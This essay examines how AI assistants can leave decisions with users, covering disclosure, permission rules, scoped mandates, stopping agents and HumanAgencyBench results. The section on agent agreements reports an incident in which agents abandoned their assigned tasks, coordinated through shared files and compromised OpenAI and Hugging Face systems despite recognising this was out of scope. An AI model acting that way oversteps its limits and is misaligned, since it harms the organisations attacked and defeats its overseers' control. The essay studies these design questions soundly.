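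An assistant should also disclose when someone else's goal affects its advice. A ride-hail assistant could tell a driver that a passenger is waiting in a suburb, that going there would help the company cover the city, and that the driver would probably earn $6 more by staying downtown. Companies have a reason not to disclose this, since the driver might then stay downtown.

OpenAI forbids its models to pursue revenue for OpenAI or other language-model companies. In one example, a user who is short of money asks about upgrading from the free plan, and the model should reply that the free plan may be enough. But the rule doesn't stop other businesses from using the model to sell their own products. In another example, a shop instructs the model to steer customers away from competitors, and the model should comply, even though customers may never see that instruction.

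Disclosure can also backfire. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) had people estimate the value of coins in a jar, with help from advisers who earned more when the estimates were high. Advisers who had to disclose this suggested higher values than those who did not, and people did not discount the advice enough to compensate. A company might likewise feel freer to favour its own hotels once it discloses this in a label. Disclosure is therefore more useful when the user can also see a ranking that leaves out the company's interest.

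### Judging the options

Uber used to describe measurements and forecasts of demand in the same words. An assistant can instead separate what it has looked up from what it predicts and what information it lacks. It might tell a driver that the airport lists nine arrivals in the next hour, that it predicts a 20-minute wait for a fare, and that it has no count of the drivers already there. The driver can check the arrivals, treat the 20-minute estimate with caution and phone a friend in the queue. Like the managers in Peru's environmental agency, users often have information that the software lacks, but they need to know what is missing before they can supply it.

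An assistant that makes repeated forecasts could also report how often they come true. This would work for forecasts that are easy to score, such as the wait at an airport. Putting a percentage on a prediction that is hard to score, such as how an ex-partner will take a message, would make a guess look like a measurement.

Showing alternatives helps only if they differ in a way the user cares about. The sales manager saw three flights, all on the morning of the meeting. A better list would have included the best option of a different kind, which was to fly the evening before. It would have explained that this option ranked lower because the hotel made it £120 more expensive, but that it avoided leaving home at 3:40 a.m.

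More choice also takes more effort. *Who Decides in AI-Mediated Learning?* (Borchers, Viberg and Kizilcec, 2026) discusses an earlier study of people learning the programming language Python. Learners who had more choice and information were more engaged and motivated but did not learn more, which the study's researchers attributed to the burden of making extra decisions. For most choices, an assistant probably needs to offer only one real alternative, provided the user can easily open the full list.

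### Does it help to make people think first?

Some designs make people think before they accept advice. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) ran an experiment in which 199 people chose ingredient swaps to cut the carbohydrates in a meal. Most had help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Of these, some had to choose for themselves before they saw its recommendation, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked. These three groups followed wrong recommendations less often than people who simply saw each recommendation with an explanation, but they still followed some.

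Users gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced this overreliance most. The designs also helped more when people enjoyed hard thinking, so they may do least for the people most inclined to let the AI decide.

Forming an answer before seeing an AI's can make people stubborn as well as careful. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato et al., 2022) studied 19 veterinary radiologists who read X-rays with an AI tool. Those who recorded a provisional answer before seeing the AI's were less likely to agree with it, whether the AI was right or wrong. They also found the AI's advice less useful and were less likely to seek a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI. A design that makes people reject good and bad advice equally makes them more independent but doesn't improve their judgement.

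These studies don't support adding a pause to every answer. A short question makes more sense when the user knows something the assistant needs. Before drafting a message to a user's ex-partner, an assistant could ask what the user hopes will happen next. The answer would improve the draft, and the question might remind the user that they don't have to send anything. People who have already thought about it should be able to skip the question.

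### Refusing

Instacart's shoppers had to let their phones ping for four minutes to refuse an order. An assistant can create a smaller version of this problem by offering a large "Confirm" button and making anyone who disagrees type an explanation. A "No" button of the same size, with no reason required, would make refusing as easy as confirming. Silence should also count as a refusal when the next step spends money or contacts another person.

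The assistant's own work can also make refusing harder. The sales manager accepted the early flight because changing it would have meant a new search and an awkward email to the client. She could have avoided both if the assistant had shown her the evening flight at the start and waited to tell the client when she would land.

Users also have more to lose by refusing suggestions when someone tracks how often they refuse. An assistant needs to remember some refusals, so that a traveller who has turned down three early flights isn't offered a fourth. But it should use that memory only for future suggestions, and she should be able to read and delete it. An acceptance rate that her employer can see is different, because it evaluates her rather than the flights.

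Employers have a fair reason to want some of this information, because frequent refusals may mean that the suggestions are bad. Alibaba improved its packing instructions by studying when workers departed from them. An employer could get much of this benefit from totals for a whole department, although totals for a team of three would do little to hide each person's choices. Totals would also make it harder to notice one person who ignores sound safety warnings, so a company may need individual records for a few dangerous tasks.

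The evidence for these measures is mostly indirect. Uber's trial of a larger font showed that presentation alone can change what people refuse, but no trial seems to have compared the same assistant with and without a refusal score.

### Which steps need permission?

When an assistant asks permission for everything, its user soon starts approving automatically, even though asking seems the safest way to protect them. Suppose an assistant takes 100 actions on each job, and its user would want to stop two of them. If it asks about all 100, and the user catches 5% of the bad ones, as people did late in Anthropic's test, the user stops one bad action in every ten jobs. If it asks about only ten, including both bad ones, and the user catches 17%, as people did early in the test, the user stops about one bad action in every three jobs.

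That is more than three times as many, but most bad actions still go through. The example also assumes that the assistant knows which ten to ask about. There are several ways to choose:

| Rule | On the Berlin trip | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Ask about everything | She approves every search, form and booking | She stops reading the requests |
| Ask by category | She approves every payment and every message | A £4 bus ticket counts the same as a £400 flight |
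| Ask by stakes | She approves whatever is costly, hard to undo or visible to others | The assistant has to guess what she would mind |

Asking by category is predictable, and ordinary software can enforce it without understanding the trip. Asking only when the stakes are high produces fewer pointless requests but depends on the assistant's judgement, which is least reliable when it has misunderstood the user. An assistant that treats price as all that matters will not ask before booking a 6 a.m. departure. A sensible compromise is to require approval for payments, deletions and messages to other people, with exceptions for small cases. The students who regretted letting an agent send an email would probably have welcomed such a rule.

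A written mandate can set these limits before work begins. For the Berlin trip, it might read:

- **Goal:** arrive rested for the 11 a.m. meeting on the 14th, at a reasonable price.
- **Budget:** up to £350, including a hotel.
- **Allowed without asking:** search, compare and hold seats that cost nothing to release.
- **Ask first:** make any non-refundable booking or send any message to the client.
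- **Time limit:** stop at 6 p.m. tomorrow, whether or not the trip is booked.

OpenAI describes a similar arrangement called a scope of autonomy. In its example, a user asks for a business trip to London. Before booking, the assistant proposes a budget of $4,000 and a 24-hour limit and checks that both are acceptable. OpenAI wants a structured record of the permitted tools, maximum cost and latest time, so that the platform can enforce and audit the limits. The assistant may not exceed them, even when that seems to be in the user's best interest, and must ask for a wider scope instead.

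A budget that the payment system enforces works even if the model misreads its instructions. Other parts of a mandate are much harder to enforce, since no payment system can check whether a traveller will arrive rested. In Yan's experiment, rules written in advance missed more overreach than individual approvals did, so a mandate should be easy to amend after the assistant first does something unexpected.

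### Changing course and stopping

Users can change their minds more easily if the assistant chooses steps that it can undo. In OpenAI's example, a user asks the assistant to clean up their inbox, including by deleting old promotional emails. The assistant should offer to archive the emails instead, and show a list of newsletters before it unsubscribes from any. OpenAI also prefers steps that the assistant can reverse to ones that the user would have to reverse.

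Keeping a decision reversible often costs money. If a fixed ticket to Berlin costs £140 and a fully refundable one costs £170, the refundable ticket is cheaper on average only if the chance of cancelling is above about 18%. A traveller who is certain to go should buy the fixed ticket. An assistant that always chose the refundable one would waste her employer's money on flexibility she didn't need.

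Closing the window may not stop an assistant, because its work may continue elsewhere. OpenAI requires every scope to have a time limit, after which the assistant does nothing until the user confirms a new scope. If the assistant has passed work to other agents, they must follow the same limits and obey the same request to stop.

If an assistant is stopped suddenly while booking a trip, the traveller can be left with a flight out and no flight home. OpenAI therefore asks its models to prepare for interruptions by making backups, recording what they have done and explaining how to reverse it. These preparations take time. A strict time limit on tasks may end a useful job while the user is asleep, but without a limit, an assistant could keep spending money on a forgotten task for weeks.

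### Should agents make agreements with each other?

The sales manager's assistant may soon deal mainly with other assistants. Suppose the client's assistant proposes moving the meeting to 9 a.m. and adding a dinner. The two assistants could settle this in a second, but the sales manager would have to get up earlier and spend her evening with the client.

Sunehag (2026), in *From Grind to Grasp*, argues that developers should train agents to let their users decide on agreements, commitments and project priorities. Agents could still do extensive work within an approved mandate and direct other agents, but they would refer any commitment beyond that mandate to the user. Sunehag, who works at Google DeepMind, draws this conclusion from a theory of how much work a system needs to reach a given result.

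The argument begins with the extra work that organisation requires. In one example, two components each hold a 0 or a 1 and must report whether the digits differ. A single process that sees both digits needs five operations. Two components with fixed roles, a sender and a reporter, need 13. Without roles, both send and both report, which takes 18 operations. Finding out who should do what can take much more work. If ten workers each suit exactly one of ten roles, finding the right assignment can take 45 trials.

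A group of independent agents may have to renegotiate roles whenever its members change. A system that a person directs can keep its established roles, but supervising and checking it takes effort. Sunehag claims that the directed system saves work only when the negotiation it avoids would take more effort than this oversight.

Sunehag also argues that agents that organise themselves pose a safety risk, because the notes and role assignments they leave for later agents can create goals that no user set. Sunehag cites an incident that OpenAI and independent investigators reported in August 2026. Across hundreds of separate runs, agents used shared files as message boards, abandoned their assigned tasks and joined collective projects. They compromised some of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Stopping a single run would not have erased the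 tasks it had left for later ones.

The safety argument does not depend on the efficiency argument. Even if independent agents became more efficient than directed ones, the sales manager would still have good reason to decide for herself whether to go to the dinner. The Hugging Face incident is evidence that the danger is real, but it also suggests that agents can understand a limit without respecting it. According to Sunehag, the agents recognised that hacking Hugging Face was out of scope, but this very rarely restrained them. Sunehag doesn't test whether the proposed training would work better, so software-enforced permissions still seem necessary.

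Referring every commitment to the user would also bring back the problem of constant prompts. The sales manager could avoid this by widening her assistant's mandate, for example to let it accept any meeting time between 10 a.m. and 4 p.m. It would still need her approval for dinner.

### What do Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models?

Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026) describes the character and behaviour the company wants Claude to have, and Anthropic treats it as the final authority on both. OpenAI added its principles on scope and side effects to the Model Spec in September 2025, according to its *Model Release Notes*. The version compared here is from October 2025, and OpenAI has revised the document several times since. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* lists an update on 29 October 2026 with clearer guidance on human intent and oversight, so some of the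 wording may have changed.

| Situation | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| The user rejects the model's advice | Voice concerns, then respect the user's wishes | Push back politely, then respect the user's final decision |
| The user relies on the model | Accept reliance the person "would endorse on reflection" | Avoid encouraging isolation or emotional reliance |
| The model acts on its own | Use discernment where roles are unclear; more detailed guidance likely later | Stay within an agreed scope, with a time limit |
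| The deployer restricts the model | Usually comply if there is plausibly a legitimate business reason | Comply unless OpenAI's own rules forbid it |

Anthropic and OpenAI agree that a model may argue with users but should let them decide their own affairs. Anthropic refers to "the user's right to make decisions about things within their own life and purview". In its example, a programmer wants to fix a bug in a way Claude thinks is wrong. Claude can object, but should then try to fix it the programmer's way. OpenAI summarised its principle in February 2025 as helping users "make their own best decisions" without steering them towards an agenda.

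They differ more in method. OpenAI's scope has explicit limits, and an outsider could check afterwards whether the assistant kept to them. Anthropic's passage on reliance requires Claude to judge what a particular person would think on reflection. This lets Claude write code for someone who just wants the code, and teach someone who has said they want to learn. But it is hard to tell from a transcript whether Claude judged correctly.

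Both companies also give deployers more authority than users. Anthropic gives users some protections that deployers can't override, and OpenAI expects deployers with overly restrictive rules to lose out to competitors. Competition might protect a shopper who can go elsewhere, but it does much less for the sales manager, because her employer chose her assistant.

### What did HumanAgencyBench measure?

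OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow the Model Spec, so neither document is good evidence of what assistants do. In *HumanAgencyBench*, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) tested 25 models for six behaviours that they think support people's ability to shape their future. They used GPT-4.1 to write and screen imaginary user requests, and kept 500 for each behaviour. Another model, o3, scored each reply out of ten, deducting points for faults. The table gives the average scores as percentages.

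| Behaviour | What the imaginary user does | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Ask clarifying questions | Leaves out crucial information | 24.2% |
| Avoid value manipulation | Puts an odd value, such as a liking for palindromes, above a benefit such as money | 42.1% |
| Correct misinformation | Includes one falsehood in a dense paragraph | 39.6% |
| Defer important decisions | Asks the model to make a major life decision and says they will act on it | 39.2% |
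| Encourage learning | Asks for guidance without the answer | 33.5% |
| Maintain social boundaries | Proposes a personal or professional relationship | 33.0% |

The averages are low partly because they include older models. Twelve of the older models scored below 10% on clarifying questions, while the newest, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.1 Opus, scored between 62% and 81%. But scores on social boundaries fell from around 90% for Claude 3.5 models to between 12% and 24% for the Claude 4 models.

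Anthropic's models were the most likely to leave a big decision with the user, averaging 59.5% on deferring important decisions, compared with 42.5% for Google's, 30.3% for Meta's, 26.1% for OpenAI's and 17.8% for xAI's. They were also the most likely to steer someone away from an unusual preference, with the lowest average for avoiding value manipulation, at 25.1%. An assistant can therefore protect a person's right to choose while trying to change what they care about.

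The test of important decisions also raises the question of whether recommending an option counts as making the decision. Sturgeon and colleagues assume that assistants shouldn't make consequential decisions after one short message, and they designed the test to reward pushing back. A typical reply expressed hesitation but ended with a recommendation. A user can still reject a clear recommendation, and an assistant that withholds its opinion leaves the user just as free but less well informed.

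People disagree about this too. In a separate check, 468 people assessed 900 replies. Agreement between an individual's scores and the average of the others' was only 0.32, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The o3 model's agreement with the average human score was 0.58, which makes it a reasonable stand-in for the group but doesn't show that the group was right.

Sturgeon and colleagues present the benchmark as a diagnostic tool and discourage treating it as a ranking. It covers single replies in English to imaginary users, so it can't show whether a model that answers well once will still do so after 50 requests for romantic messages. Anthropic's later study of real Claude conversations looked at such exchanges, but it measured the potential for harm and did not compare models from different companies.

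### Two answers about a job offer

A firm recommendation can leave the decision with the user. Suppose someone earning £41,000 has an offer of £47,000 and must reply by Friday. They have told an assistant that they are bored, want to earn more and collect their son from school on Wednesdays. The new job would add an hour's travel a day. A directive answer might be:

> Take the job. It pays more and you're bored where you are. Send the acceptance below today and hand in your notice on Monday.

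The assistant could recommend the same thing differently:

> I'd take the job. You said you wanted more money and a change, and it pays £6,000 more. You'd travel an extra hour a day, so that's about £26 before tax for each extra hour. I'm guessing from the advert alone that the work will be more interesting. The best reason to stay is that you can collect your son on Wednesdays. If you'd lose that and it matters more to you than the money, I'd turn the offer down. You could ask about Wednesdays before you reply on Friday. I'd wait for a signed contract before resigning, because resigning is the step that's hard to undo. I can draft an acceptance, a refusal or the question about Wednesdays.

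In the new answer, the assistant is just as clear about what it would do, but it ties the recommendation to goals the user stated, says which part is a guess, and identifies the fact that would reverse it. Only the user knows how much those Wednesdays matter. The directive answer included an acceptance ready to send, so saying yes took much less work than saying no. In the new answer, the assistant offers to draft either reply.

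It is also about five times as long, and some users will stop after the first sentence, so the recommendation should come first, followed closely by the strongest reason against it. It is unclear whether people would make better decisions with the longer answer. A trial could give people one version or the other and ask them six months later whether they would make the same choice again.

### What if the user wants to be told what to do?

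Some people would find even this answer too cautious. Someone who has read a job offer six times and asks for a yes or no doesn't want to go over the details again. Sturgeon and colleagues accept that experienced users may prefer an immediate answer over a clarifying question, even if the model has to make assumptions. Anthropic warns that being unhelpful is never automatically safe, and calls paternalism and moralising disrespectful.

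This objection is right about most requests. If the user asks for a one-word answer, "Accept" is a good reply. They chose the adviser and the question, and they can still ignore the answer. An assistant that insists on a discussion replaces the user's view of how to decide with its own.

The assistant should still mention an important fact that the user seems not to know, such as a clause that lets the new employer withdraw the offer. It should also confirm before it sends a resignation, unless the user has clearly authorised this. It can do each in a sentence and still give a direct answer.

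Leaving decisions with users is harder when their wish to be told what to do is part of the problem. Someone who asks an assistant to write their hundredth message to an ex-partner may want the script now but wish next month that the assistant had asked a question first. Anthropic's standard, that reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection, fits this case, but an assistant can't observe that reflection. If it guesses, it may treat a user who is content with the help as too dependent on it.

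Users could settle some of this themselves at a calmer time. Someone might want one-line answers about work, but want the assistant to ask them a question before it writes anything to their ex-partner. They could still skip the question or cancel the setting, unlike someone bound by the promise to follow advice that Hobbes describes. The assistant could remind them why they chose the setting, then write the message if they still wanted it.
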